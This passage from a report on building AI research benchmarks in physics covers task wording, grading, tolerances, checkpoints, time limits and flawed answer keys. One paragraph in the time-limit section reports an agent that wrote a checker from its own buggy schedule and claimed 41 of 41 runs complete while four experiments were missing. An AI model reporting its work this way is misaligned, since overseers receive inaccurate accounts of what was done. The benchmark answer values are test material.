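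The rule works less well for conventions, because specialists can fail to notice that something obvious to them is a convention. The proposal includes the phrase "we work in a nearest-neighbor-Rydberg-blockade regime". You and colleagues think this means the agent should approximate the model accordingly, or discard measurements that violate the blockade. An agent could also read it as a description of the apparatus and simulate everything, including the rare cases in which two neighbours are excited at once. The two readings can give slightly different values of σ, so by the test above the statement should specify which one is meant.

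GPT-6 Astra failed the task in all three rollouts that the physicists audited. They counted the misreading as a failure to follow instructions, but also called the blockade assumption unclear. The misreading did not affect the result, because the agent made other serious mistakes. It took more measurements than would be realistic on a real apparatus, skipped calibration and misunderstood the effect of the free ends.

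Stating the assumption without giving away the method takes some care. Telling the agent to use a blockade model with second-order corrections would answer one of the questions it is supposed to research. The task author could instead ask for σ calculated only over states in which no two neighbours are excited, which specifies the quantity but leaves the choice of model open.

GPT-6 Astra had trouble with the instructions in 26% of the 143 rollouts it failed. In many of these cases, the task authors believed a human specialist would have understood them. They may be right, but people who have spent months on a project are poor judges of what they have left unsaid, and one rollout on a neutron-star task was wrongly marked as failed because a convention was ambiguous. An author can check the task statement by asking a colleague who hasn't seen the solution to write down exactly what the task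 requires.

### Whether to disclose the grading conditions

FrontierPhysics hides its rubrics from the agent. For the Rydberg task, the rubric requires the agent to use at least three relevant sources correctly, including one for the simplified model of the chain. The agent is told to discuss the literature but has to work out which papers a physicist would expect to see.

Lee and colleagues took the opposite approach in Into the Unknown. Each specification begins with the research direction and the knowledge needed to pursue it. It then separates the components that must stay fixed, such as the experimental setting, from the design space the agent can explore. Fixing these components keeps the new results comparable with the original paper's. In one task, the agent has to replace an improvised S-shaped curve in a model of atomic forces with a physically justified function. The task statement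 identifies the curve and leaves the agent to find the function.

The specification also contains the scientist's success conditions, the required files, the computing resources and the rules of conduct, such as the rule that every number in the paper must trace back to a log entry. The rubrics turn these conditions into questions for the judge without adding secret ones. Lee and colleagues want all the difficulty to come from carrying out the research, not from information that only the grader has.

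The scientist's success conditions are hard to keep from the agent in this benchmark, because they are the only definition of success. Without them, an instruction to pursue a direction would be about as vague as asking how large a molecule is. But disclosing them can also leave the agent with less planning to do. If a scientist requires a comparison with a certain older method, the agent doesn't have to think of making that comparison.

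The scientists first described a direction and the criteria for success. Claude Opus 5 turned these descriptions into draft specifications and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits, an average of about seven per task. This probably saved them a lot of time, but a model can fill a gap in a description with a plausible requirement that the scientist never intended and may not notice when editing.

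The tasks were hard even though the agents knew the conditions. Of the 135 submissions in 2026, 128 lacked adequate versions of required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation runs. Fewer submissions, 83, missed the scientific targets. The other 52 met the targets but failed for other reasons, such as incomplete records, a departure from the protocol or a weak analysis. A long specification therefore tests both whether an agent can keep track of many explicit requirements and whether it can do research. Scientists need both abilities, but someone who wants to measure planning should look at the two kinds of failure separately.

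A hidden condition seems fair if a competent researcher would meet it without prompting. Most physicists would check a new simulation against a known case, so a task author can reasonably leave that requirement out and see whether the agent does it. Hiding a requirement for a timestamped plan file seems unfair, because nobody would think to produce one without being told to.

### When the answer depends on the method

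The distinction between what counts as an answer and how to reach it works badly when the reference answer is itself an approximation. The first part of the PRL-Bench sample task asks how the lowest energy of a 5 × 5 lattice responds to a change in a coupling g. The statement names the tensor-network method and sets its parameter D to 6. D limits how much quantum entanglement the approximation can represent, so it is purely a matter of method. But a different D may give a slightly different energy, and the reference answer for the first derivative is given to ten decimal places, as 29.2609913710. To make that number unique, the task writer has to specify the approximation that produced it.

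One remedy is to ask for the exact physical quantity and accept any answer within a tolerance that covers the error of every good method. Solvers could then use any technique they liked, but this works only if the good methods agree reasonably well. It might not work for another part of the sample task, which follows a disturbance on a 6 × 6 lattice through time, because errors in such calculations often build up until different approximations no longer agree.

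The same statement reveals the method but leaves the result ambiguous, because it gives the total energy as H = H_M + H_B + H_E without defining the three terms. Physicists write such terms in more than one way, sometimes with a constant added. If that constant is multiplied by g, it changes the first derivative, and a correct calculation could then disagree with the reference answer.

PRL-Bench tasks need a unique answer, so they supply a lot of background, which makes them somewhat less open, and they leave out the falsification of wrong hypotheses. If the statement supplies a framework that the task writer knows will work, the solver never has to consider a plausible alternative, test it and give it up.

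This is a serious omission, because agents seem to be bad at that. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ríos-García and colleagues that examined agents' reasoning across eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief because something had refuted it in only 26%. These failures occurred even when the final answers were correct.

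### Simulated worlds with invented laws

DiscoverPhysics is an attempt to test this ability with tasks that still have a checkable answer. It has 22 simulated worlds in which particles move according to laws that differ from the standard ones. In some worlds, gravity weakens unusually fast with distance. Others have invisible particles, an extra dimension, or a force that periodically switches between attraction and repulsion. Eleven of the worlds are public, and the other 11 are private.

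The task statement can give very little information. It tells the agent that it is in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours, that it must discover them by experiment, and how to use the tools. It doesn't describe the force or mention that there may be invisible particles. The task still has a definite correct answer, because a program generates every observation from a law built into the simulation. An ordinary theoretical task has to include a full description of the system, but here the agent can learn about the system by running experiments. The three-atom device in the Rydberg task serves the same purpose on a smaller scale.

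In each round, the agent chooses the starting positions, velocities and charges of some test particles and the times at which to observe them. The simulator returns their paths with 5% noise. The agent can also propose a law and have a program fit the law's parameters to the data so far. The agent has 16 rounds by default and must use at least two, according to *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), which reuses three of the worlds.

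At the end, the agent submits a short written explanation and a Python function that predicts how particles move. The grader runs the function on new particles and measures the squared error in their positions, divided by how much those positions vary. A judge model compares the explanation with a rubric that experts wrote for that world. To pass, the agent needs an error below 0.1 and an explanation score of at least 0.9 out of 1. The task requires both because a flexible formula can predict the paths well while having little to do with the real law.

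Wiemann and colleagues tested 11 models in May 2026, with five attempts at each world. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Mean explanation score | Typical prediction error | Pass@1 | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 11 of 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 8 of 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 2 of 22 |
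| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 1 of 22 |

Four of the 11 models never passed a world. Only Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half of the worlds, and only with five attempts, although Wiemann and colleagues describe the strongest agents in general as doing so. But GPT-5.5 passed eight worlds, up from one for GPT-5.4, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably do better.

GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions than Claude Opus 4.7 but passed fewer worlds. Its explanations and pass rate barely improved after four rounds, while its predictions kept getting better. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on every measure up to 16 rounds. Wiemann and colleagues think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the law's parameters when it should reconsider the law itself. The judge was another Claude model, but simple favouritism towards its own family is unlikely to explain these results,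 because it preferred GPT-5.5's explanations when both models had only two, four or eight rounds.

To test whether the agents chose their experiments well, the researchers also ran a version in which a program picked the particles' starting conditions at random. Both leading models did better with their own experiments. Open-source models did about equally well either way, which suggests they gained little from choosing.

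Even the strongest models failed in the worlds with hidden structure, such as invisible matter, three kinds of particle or an extra dimension, mainly because they experimented too little. In one failed attempt, the agent observed its particles at too few moments to notice that the force changed over time. The task statement gave no hint to check for this, whereas a conventional one would probably have mentioned the time dependence to make the answer unique.

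The worlds have features that physicists have studied for decades, such as fast-fading forces, hidden matter and extra dimensions, so a model can work through a list of known departures from standard physics. The required output also gives a hint. In Wiemann and colleagues' example, the Python function takes the positions of two particles and a property of each, which suggests a force between pairs. The prompt also warns that the usual laws may not apply, though in real research that is often the hardest thing to suspect.

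The worlds in DiscoverPhysics are also small, with a few dozen particles at most, and have no faulty instruments. *SciResearch-Eval* (November 2026) adds simulators that may be wrong, so the agent has to decide how far to trust them. It also grades the agent's decisions along the way, including which experiments it runs and how it reports uncertainty. DiscoverPhysics grades only the law and explanation the agent submits at the end.

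## Building a long workflow: subtasks, starting materials and time limits

After writing the task statement, the task author still has to decide how to divide the work, which files the agent starts with and when to stop the agent. These decisions determine how long the task is, and benchmark papers use "long" to mean at least three different things.

A task can be long because it has many steps that depend on one another, because it takes many hours to run, or because it comes with a large record of earlier decisions that the agent has to respect. It can be long in one of these ways without being long in the others. Training a neural network overnight can involve a single decision and nine hours of waiting. A CritPt challenge takes a long derivation, but GPT-5 without tools used only about 25,000 tokens of reasoning on each attempt and had no files to manage. Adding a table to a half-written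 paper is quick, but an agent can easily get it wrong by ignoring a convention that the researcher settled weeks ago. An agent might handle one kind of length well and another badly, so "long-horizon" in a benchmark's title doesn't help much in interpreting a score.

### How dependence lowers a score

An agent that does each step correctly 90% of the time will get the final answer to a five-step task right 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time if every step needs the result of the step before. The same agent averages 90% of the points if the five steps are separate parts worth one point each.

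Part of this difference comes from the scoring. The agent also gets all five separate parts right only 59% of the time. If the grader gives a point for each correct step of the strict chain, the average score is (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵)/5, or 74%.

| | All five steps correct | Average share of the points |
|---|---|---|
| Strict chain | 59% | 74% |
| Five separate parts | 59% | 90% |

So dependence costs this agent 16 points, and counting only the final answer costs another 15.

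The calculation again assumes independent errors and no repairs. An agent that repaired half its mistakes would get each step right 95% of the time and finish 77% of the chains. Clustered errors also raise the figure. If the agent had mastered nine topics in ten and knew nothing about the tenth, it would finish 90% of the chains, because each chain would go entirely right or entirely wrong. Errors cluster quite strongly in the results below, so the 59% is only an illustration.

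One advantage of strict chains is that they magnify differences between models. An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps beats one that succeeds at 90% by five points when each step is scored separately, but by 18 points when the agent must complete five steps in a row. However, if an agent fails the first step of a chain, the result doesn't show whether it could have done the other four.

### Separate subtasks in PRL-Bench

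Zhang and colleagues divide each PRL-Bench task into fairly independent subtasks so that an early error doesn't spread through the rest. Their sample lattice task has four parts: calculating how the energy responds to the coupling, following the disturbance through time, examining a symmetry, and finding the energy in the middle of a lattice. No part uses a number from another, so a solver who gets the first energy wrong can still earn full marks for the disturbance.

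The four parts are not fully independent, because a solver would probably use the same tensor-network code for all of them, and one bug could make every answer wrong. The last part also counts the same result more than once. It requires the total energy at three times, but energy is constant in this system, so the answer is −34.64316 each time. The answer key has one point for each value and another for recognising that energy is conserved, so one correct calculation can earn four points.

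Making the parts independent removes much of what makes a workflow long-horizon in the sense Zhang and colleagues want. The task author has already decided which calculations to do, and the agent doesn't have to judge whether its first result is reliable enough to build on, or return to it if the fourth makes no sense. Some steps within the parts still depend on earlier ones, since the agent has to find the lowest-energy state before disturbing it.

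The choice also affects what the score means. In April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 44.27 out of 100. This is the average share of points earned, so a model could reach it without completing any task.

### CritPt's challenges and checkpoints

A benchmark can also test the whole problem and its parts separately. Zhu and colleagues divided CritPt's 71 challenges into 190 checkpoints, two to four per challenge. (The test set has 70 challenges and 187 checkpoints. The remaining challenge and its checkpoints are the published example.) Some checkpoints are steps in the derivation. Others are simplified versions of the problem, such as the one-dimensional case, or special cases, such as the high-temperature limit.

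The model attempts the full challenge in one conversation and works through the checkpoints in order in another. In one version of the checkpoint test, the model continues from its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the other, it receives the correct answer to each checkpoint before attempting the next.

In the published example, on quantum error detection, the first checkpoint is about a four-qubit state that a circuit prepares with two gates. Each gate has an error with probability p, and the error is equally likely to be any of 15 types. Three of the 15 leave this state unchanged, so each gate damages the state with probability 12p/15. The fidelity, which measures how well the result matches the intended state, is therefore (1 − 12p/15)². For the second checkpoint, the solver discards every run in which the code detects an error and must work out which combinations of errors escape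 detection. The third checkpoint is about a longer circuit with an extra qubit, and it repeats the challenge question word for word.

GPT-5 had the best scores at both levels in September 2025:

| GPT-5 with | Full challenges | Checkpoints, own earlier answers | Checkpoints, correct earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 5.7% | 15.3% | 20.0% |
| Code interpreter | 10.6% | 20.0% | 23.9% |
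| Code interpreter and web search | 12.6% | 21.4% | 24.5% |

Many checkpoints are easier questions than the challenges they belong to. Working through them also gives the model a plan, because they show what to calculate first, even if the model gets that calculation wrong. The gap between challenge and checkpoint scores therefore reflects more than the difficulty of joining steps together.

The published example allows a fairer comparison because its last checkpoint and its challenge are the same question. Without tools, GPT-5 got the first two checkpoints right in all five attempts but failed the third and last checkpoint and the challenge every time, so the last step was too hard for it even with guidance. With a code interpreter, it got the question right in five of five attempts as a checkpoint and four of five as a challenge. This is only one problem, but it gives no sign that GPT-5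 could do each step and failed only to connect them.

The two checkpoint columns are easier to compare, because the questions are identical. Giving GPT-5 the correct earlier answers raised its score without tools by 4.7 points. The first checkpoint in each set has no earlier answer, so the gain on the later checkpoints was probably about 7.5 points. Earlier mistakes therefore caused some of the later failures. But GPT-5 still failed 80% of the time when it had the correct earlier answers, so in September 2025 the difficulty of individual steps was a bigger obstacle than accumulated errors.

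The scores also show that errors cluster. If three independent steps each had a 20% chance of success, all three would succeed only 0.8% of the time, but GPT-5 solved the challenges in 5.7% of its attempts. One reason is that a solver can skip a checkpoint that is only a simplified case. Another is that some challenges suited GPT-5 much better than others. It solved three of the 70 in at least four out of five attempts, and those three account for at least 12 of its 20 correct attempts.

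Challenge scores have risen sharply since then. On the leaderboard in *CritPt Benchmark*, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first in late November 2026 with 35.7%, without a harness. That is higher than GPT-5's checkpoint score, even when GPT-5 had every tool and the correct earlier answers. Artificial Analysis runs only the full challenges, so its leaderboard doesn't show whether the gap between challenge and checkpoint scores has narrowed.

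CritPt's developers have also released a revised version, CritPt v2. Artificial Analysis' overall index now includes a hard subset of 40 of v2's 70 problems, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Scores on that subset are not comparable with the 35.7%.

### Partial credit for one long job

Checkpoints give away part of the plan. A grader can avoid this by measuring progress only after the agent has finished. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, tested 17 models on 46 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or detecting extreme events in climate data. The agent receives only the overall goal. At the end, a deterministic verifier inspects the files and gives each subtask k a score r_k between 0 and 1. With a weight w_k for each subtask, the reward for the whole task is

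R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

A rollout passes if R is at least 0.95. Tests that the agent can see contribute little to the reward, most of which comes from handling harder inputs that the agent never sees.

Grok 4.5 did best in the October 2026 results. It passed 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) and got a perfect reward on nine (19.6%), with an average reward of 0.51. Across all 782 rollouts, 50 passed and 241 earned less than 0.05. The other 491 (62.8%) made partial progress that pass-or-fail scoring would have recorded as zero. Kimi K2.6, for example, passed no tasks but earned 0.94 on one and averaged 0.25.

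An agent's reward depends on how the task author chose the subtasks and weights, so a reward of 0.5 doesn't mean that the agent was halfway to finishing. The last subtask may be harder than all the others combined. Li and colleagues use average reward to rank four models that solved one task each, but the averages range only from 0.27 to 0.32 and each model tried each task only once, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

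### Starting in the middle of a project

Task authors also have to choose what the agent starts with. For Into the Unknown, Lee and colleagues put the original paper's code and data in an orderly folder and converted the paper to plain text, because they wanted to test whether agents could pursue a new direction, not rebuild old work. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, many tasks start from a complete project with deliberate faults. In both cases, the agent gets materials that someone has prepared for it. Real project folders are full of old drafts, misleading filenames and abandoned runs, and whoever takes over has to work out which files still matter.

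*ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from recorded sessions in which researchers used AI agents on their own projects. For each task, Lin and colleagues picked one of the researcher's requests and replayed the recorded file changes up to that moment to recreate the folder as it was, without tidying it. The folder has 41 files on average, and in 65% of the tasks it includes files that an agent wrote earlier in the session. If the replay didn't match the transcript, or a necessary dependency was missing, they discarded that starting point.

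The agent receives the folder, the request and a summary of earlier instructions that still apply. On average, the summary condenses 36 earlier messages and cites about ten that still apply. It leaves out plans the original agent made but did not carry out, since those could give away the solution.

A typical task is a single step in a project, with two or three files to deliver, so its length comes from the record rather than the number of steps. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that could no longer train its model. It got training running again in two rollouts, so a test that checked only whether training resumed would have passed both. One repair met all 20 conditions on the hidden checklist. The other met 16, because the agent had changed how the program handled coordinates and some of its training objectives, contrary to a reference paper in the folder.

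In November 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol was the best of seven models, meeting 92.7% of the conditions on average and every condition in 66.2% of its rollouts. Errors cluster here too, since tasks have 15.6 conditions on average and independent errors would have produced a perfect result only about 31% of the time.

Lin and colleagues tested how much the project's history mattered by scoring the same finished work from three models against different sets of conditions. They first counted only the explicit delivery requirements and general professional norms, then added requirements from the project's history and the files in the folder. The full checklist also includes a few conditions that emerged only when the researcher later had the work redone, but that a competent researcher could have inferred at the time.

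| Model | Delivery and general norms | With history and workspace requirements | Full checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% | 28.0% |

Some of the fall in the pass rate is automatic, because a rollout has to meet every condition to pass and extra conditions of any kind can only lower the rate. A better comparison would add the same number of ordinary conditions and measure how far the pass rate fell. The differences between models are more informative than the fall itself. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 are less than half a point apart on delivery and general norms, but 11.6 points apart once the history counts, so a benchmark with a clean starting folder might have ranked them about equal.

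ARE-bench still makes the history easier to use than it would be in practice, because the summary separates the instructions that apply from those the researcher dropped. An agent on a real project would often have to do that itself.

### When to stop the agent

Time limits vary widely. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench allows 90 minutes per task. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, allows five hours, and FrontierPhysics allows ten. Other benchmarks set a separate limit for each task. The 50 physics tasks in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026) have limits from 30 minutes to 12 hours, and 34 of them allow an hour or less. Limits in ARE-bench range from 30 minutes to 48 hours. Into the Unknown has no time limit.

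A single time limit is simple, but it can turn the benchmark into a test of speed. In one analysis of 660 unsuccessful rollouts from Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% ended because time ran out while the agent was still working. The main results imply 72 more unsuccessful rollouts, so the analysis may leave out two of the models. Li and colleagues accept that their rankings partly reflect how fast models work. Some of that speed may depend on the server rather than the model's ability, since a slow server allows fewer steps in 90 minutes. The limit also doesn't seem to have been uniform, because one model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes per task.

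Separate limits avoid cutting off a slow but necessary calculation. They can also act as a hint, because an agent that knows it has 30 minutes and eight processor cores can conclude that the task doesn't need a large simulation.

The benchmark's developers need a rule for rollouts that are cut short. In FrontierPhysics, You and colleagues count a rollout that reaches the time limit or runs out of memory, because they attribute these failures to the model. They repeat a rollout if the cloud service failed, since an unreliable server could otherwise lower a model's score.

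In early experiments for *Into the Unknown*, agents often stopped before their submissions were complete. Lee and colleagues therefore restart a stopped agent up to five times and have it review its own work, until it judges the submission complete. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours, or about 14 hours each.

Longer runs did not go with better work. Lee and colleagues measured the relationship with Somers' D, which compares submissions in pairs. It is roughly the share of pairs in which the longer run met more of the grading conditions, minus the share in which it met fewer. A value of 1 would mean that the longer run always did better, and −1 that it always did worse. These figures cover all 135 submissions, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

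| Submissions compared | Integrity conditions | Conditions specific to the research direction |
|---|---|---|
| Different agents on the same paper | −0.313 (−0.446 to −0.167) | −0.324 (−0.454 to −0.191) |
| The same agent on different papers | −0.023 (−0.201 to 0.181) | −0.056 (−0.261 to 0.136) |

The values across agents are negative mostly because the slower agents were also the weaker ones. The published median running times cover only 105 submissions, apparently from the seven agents other than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Of these, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the longest median, 19.5 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the shortest, 2.9 hours. In the results for all 135 submissions, DeepSeek V4 Pro met 52% of the conditions specific to the research direction, and GPT-5.6 Sol met 75%.

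For the same agent on different papers, the relationship is close to zero. Extra time could still help, because harder papers probably take longer and also turn out worse, which could hide the benefit. Testing this would require giving the same agent different time limits on the same task. The DiscoverPhysics experiments ran a similar test by varying the number of rounds, and whether more rounds helped depended on the model.

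Extra time can't help an agent that wrongly concludes it has finished. In one Into the Unknown submission, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so it reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. The agent kept trusting the checker in later reviews. Li and colleagues found 14 rollouts in which the agent chose to stop with a reward of at least 0.75 but below the pass mark. On one task, seven different models stopped with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left.

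## Making the outcome checkable: reference answers, hidden tests and expert baselines

An agent has to finish a task with something a grader can check, however long the task takes. The task can leave the choice of method open if every sound method leads to the same result. In the chain-molecule problem, a derivation and a simulation both give 10.0 nm, so the grader needs to check only that number.

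A checkable result usually takes one of three forms. The agent can submit a number or formula, which the grader compares with a reference answer. It can submit a function, which the grader runs on inputs the agent hasn't seen. Or it can submit an improved version of an existing solution, and the grader measures its performance, which is possible even if nobody knows the best answer.

### How close a number has to be

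A tolerance is the largest difference from the reference answer that still counts as correct. It should be wide enough to accept answers from every sound method and narrow enough to exclude those from mistakes the author can foresee. In the chain problem, the 1% tolerance rejects 9.7 nm, the result of taking the square root too early, but a 5% tolerance would accept it.

The narrower tolerance also makes the task harder for solvers who simulate. An estimate from 100 random chains has a standard error of about 2.6%, so a correct program would miss the 1% target about 70% of the time. With 2,600 chains, it would succeed about 95% of the time. This is fair if the task statement includes the tolerance, because the solver can then work out how many chains it needs. Otherwise, a solver with a correct program can fail because it ran too few chains.

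An answer with a mistake in its units will fall outside any sensible tolerance. The laser in FrontierPhysics's Rydberg task has a strength of 2π × 6 MHz, or 37.7 million radians per second. Dropping the 2π from the final answer makes it wrong by a factor of more than six. Zhu and colleagues therefore specify all symbols, conventions and units in the CritPt problems.

Physicists set the tolerance for each numerical answer in CritPt according to how sensitive the problem is. If the result is exact, the answer must by default match it to 12 significant digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16, so a correct formula passes with some room for rounding. A simulation accurate to four digits fails, so the default rules out most numerical routes to an exact answer. That is reasonable if the problem is meant to test for the exact result, but the solver needs to know that an exact result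 is required.

### Formulas that look different

Solvers who take different routes often write the same formula in different ways. The second checkpoint in CritPt's published example asks how faithfully a circuit prepares a four-qubit state if the solver keeps only the runs in which the code detects no error. Each gate fails with probability p. The reference answer is

F = 1 − (16/75)p² / (1 − (8/5)p + (64/75)p²)

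The denominator is the probability that a run passes the check, and the fraction is the share of those runs with damage that escaped detection. Another solver could start from the probability that the state is undamaged, which is (1 − (4/5)p)² from the first checkpoint, and divide it by the probability of passing:

F = (1 − (4/5)p)² / (1 − (8/5)p + (64/75)p²)

The expressions are equal because (1 − (4/5)p)² expands to 1 − (8/5)p + (48/75)p², and 48 = 64 − 16. A program that compared them as text would mark one solver's correct answer wrong.

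CritPt's grader uses SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It first applies SymPy's equivalence test, then tries to simplify the expressions, and finally runs routines the developers wrote for particular answers. These routines are needed because no algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions a physicist might write.

The model writes its solution freely, without having to use SymPy, and then copies the final answer into a code template. Zhu and colleagues separate the steps because converting to code too early can distort the derivation. But a copying error counts as a wrong answer.

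### Functions that the grader runs

When a formula is too complicated for SymPy or has too many equivalent forms, CritPt requires the answer as a Python function. The grader runs it on test cases that physicists chose to cover realistic values and edge conditions. The function normally has 30 seconds to run, but the problem's author can allow more.

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had already used this format for its problems. Each problem specifies the function's inputs and outputs, and the grader runs the model's function and the expert's on the same values, including negative or complex ones where they make sense. TPBench avoids multiple-choice questions because a model could guess the answer without understanding the problem.

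The same format works when the result is an algorithm. In *The FrontierOR Challenge* (2026), an operations research competition, an agent has to write a function that receives a problem and a time limit and returns a solution. It can test the function on public instances and fix it before submitting.

A function test catches a wrong function only if it uses inputs where the function's output differs from the correct value by more than the tolerance. Suppose the grader tested the four-qubit formula at p = 0.01 with a tolerance of 1%. The correct value is 0.99998, so a function that always returned 1 would pass. At p = 0.5 the correct value is 0.871, so that function would fail. The tempting approximation 1 − (16/75)p² would also fail, because it gives 0.947, which is well outside the tolerance.

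Sometimes the task author can calculate how many test inputs are enough. The answer to the full CritPt challenge is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials. Two different expressions of this form can agree at no more than ten values of p, so 11 exact comparisons would expose any wrong answer of the same form. Functions in general have no such guarantee. A program that is correct except near a phase transition will pass unless a test input is close to the transition.

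### Making answers hard to guess

Many results in physics are simple numbers such as 0, 1/2 or π, which a model can guess without working them out. Universal quantities are a particular problem because they have the same value in many different systems, so a model may remember the value without having analysed the system. The exponent 1/8 in the Rydberg task is one of these. The critical detuning is safer to check because it depends on the details of that chain.

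For CritPt, Zhu and colleagues choose systems and quantities for which wrong reasoning gives a visibly different answer. Most answers contain at least one quantity specific to the system, such as a decimal to several places, a large integer or an expression that depends on the number of dimensions.

Guessing matters most when scores are low. If seven of CritPt's 70 test challenges had been yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed on those seven and failed the rest would have scored 5% on average, close to the 5.7% that GPT-5 scored without tools in September 2025. When a yes-or-no question is necessary, CritPt asks several related ones and gives credit only if every answer is right. With five independent questions, a model that guesses would get credit once in 32 attempts on average.

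They apply the same rule to arrays and other composite answers, where every component has to match. This makes lucky passes very unlikely but also penalises small slips.

### PRL-Bench's lattice task and its answer key

The sample task that Zhang and colleagues published with PRL-Bench shows how much can go wrong with reference answers. It is about lattice gauge theory, which describes forces through fields on the links of a grid, and it uses a tensor-network method with a parameter D, the bond dimension.

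| Subtask | Reference answers | Points in the heading | Points item by item | Missing from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First and second derivatives of the lowest energy with respect to the coupling g, 5 × 5 lattice | 29.2609913710 and −179.0345184105 | 2 | 2 | The meaning of a second setting, D_k |
| 2. Squares of two alternating patterns, D_x and D_y, and their symmetry, 6 × 6 lattice | 0.2421075221119777 for both, equal by symmetry | 3 | 3 | Formulas for D_x and D_y, the bond dimension |
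| 3. Energy in the central region, 4 × 4 lattice | −4.3252682631 | 1 | 1 | Which region is central, the bond dimension |
| 4. Spread of a local disturbance through time, 6 × 6 lattice | 0.56388, 0.80091 and 0.65918 for the field, −34.64316 for the energy each time | 5 | 8 | Where the disturbance starts, the bond dimension |

The headings add up to 11 points, but the items add up to 14. The difference comes from the fourth subtask, where the heading gives five points and the items add up to eight: three for field values, three for energies, one for recognising that energy is conserved and one for describing how the disturbance spreads. Without the energy values, the items would match the heading, so the task's author may not have meant those values to count separately.

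The difference affects scores considerably. Under the itemised key, a solver who calculates the conserved energy once, without simulating any dynamics, can earn four of 14 points, or 29%. If the energies carried no separate points, the same solver would earn one of 11, or 9%. The judge model, GPT-5, has instructions to add up the points and convert them to a 0–100 scale, but they don't specify which total to use.

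The second subtask also counts one result twice. The two reference values agree to all 16 digits, which would be unusual for numerical estimates calculated separately. The task's author may have calculated one and copied it, or used a method that enforced the symmetry. Only eight of the 11 numerical answers in the key are distinct.

### Digits without a tolerance

Neither the key nor the judge's instructions include a tolerance. The judge must be "strict" and credit answers that match sufficiently, so it has to decide whether 29.26 is close enough to 29.2609913710.

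Few of these digits could be reproducible. A solver with a program for the energy E(g) might estimate the second derivative from three nearby energies:

[E(g + δ) − 2E(g) + E(g − δ)]/δ²

An error of up to ε in each energy can cause an error of 4ε/δ² in the result. With a step of δ = 0.01, an energy error of 0.000001 can change the second derivative by 0.04, so a careful solver might report −179.07 instead of −179.03. To get the tenth decimal right with this step, the energies would need errors of about 10⁻¹⁵, which is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers in ordinary computer arithmetic if the energy is around 30.

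A solver can differentiate more accurately, but its answer would still depend on how well it had optimised the tensor network. The long decimals in the PRL-Bench key come from an approximation, unlike the similar-looking ones in CritPt's exact results. Most of the digits in the PRL-Bench key are specific to one run of one program, and a physicist with a better program would get different digits.

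The field values in the fourth subtask have only five decimals, but the fifth may also be unreliable. The statement sets the time step to 0.005 without specifying how to advance the simulation by one step. A common type of method has an error proportional to the square of the time step, or 0.000025 times a factor that depends on the problem.

### Settings missing from the statement

A tolerance wouldn't help if solvers calculated different quantities. The missing definitions of the energy terms affect the whole task, and other gaps affect single subtasks.

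In the second subtask, D_x is probably an average over the lattice with alternating signs. A 6 × 6 lattice has 36 points but only 30 horizontal links, so a solver might divide the sum by either number. Dividing by 30 instead of 36 makes the squared value 44% larger.

The third subtask asks for the energy of the central 3 × 3 part of a 4 × 4 lattice. If both sizes count points, no 3 × 3 block is in the centre, because an extra row and column are left on one side. If the 3 × 3 part means the squares between the points, it covers the whole lattice. If 4 × 4 counts squares, the lattice has 25 points, but the statement requires exactly half the points to be filled, which is impossible for particles that sit on them.

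In the fourth subtask, the solver creates a disturbance in one square and reports the field at squares (0,0), (0,1) and (1,1) at later times. The result depends on how far those squares are from the starting square, but the problem statement doesn't specify the starting square. A solver could guess the centre of the lattice or (0,0), but it couldn't use physics to work out which was intended.

So the problem statement doesn't fix every setting that the answers depend on. The source paper contains some of the missing definitions, but the solver can't look them up because PRL-Bench disables search. A model that had seen the paper in training would have an advantage unrelated to planning. The judge might also record a wrong guess about a convention as a conceptual error, so some of the conceptual errors that Zhang and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge may come from gaps in the statements.

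One task is little evidence about the other 99, although Zhang and colleagues present it as representative. The developers acknowledge that imperfections may remain despite the experts' checks. OpenAI's benchmark *GeneBench Pro* had similar flaws. After outside experts reviewed 82 of its 129 problems, its developers redesigned problems whose targets were not "sufficiently identifiable", meaning that the prompt and data didn't determine one answer well enough.

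Most of the faults in the lattice task would be easy to fix. The author could write out the energy terms and the two patterns, mark the starting square on a diagram and ask for the energy once. To set the tolerances, the author could repeat each calculation with a larger bond dimension and a smaller time step and see which digits stay the same. Ideally, a second physicist would then solve the task from the statement alone with different software. If the two answers differed by more than the tolerance, something would still be missing.

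### Scoring an improvement

Many research problems have no known best answer, but it is easy to tell whether one solution is better than another. For these problems, the task author supplies a working solution and a way to measure performance, and the agent tries to improve the result by any method.

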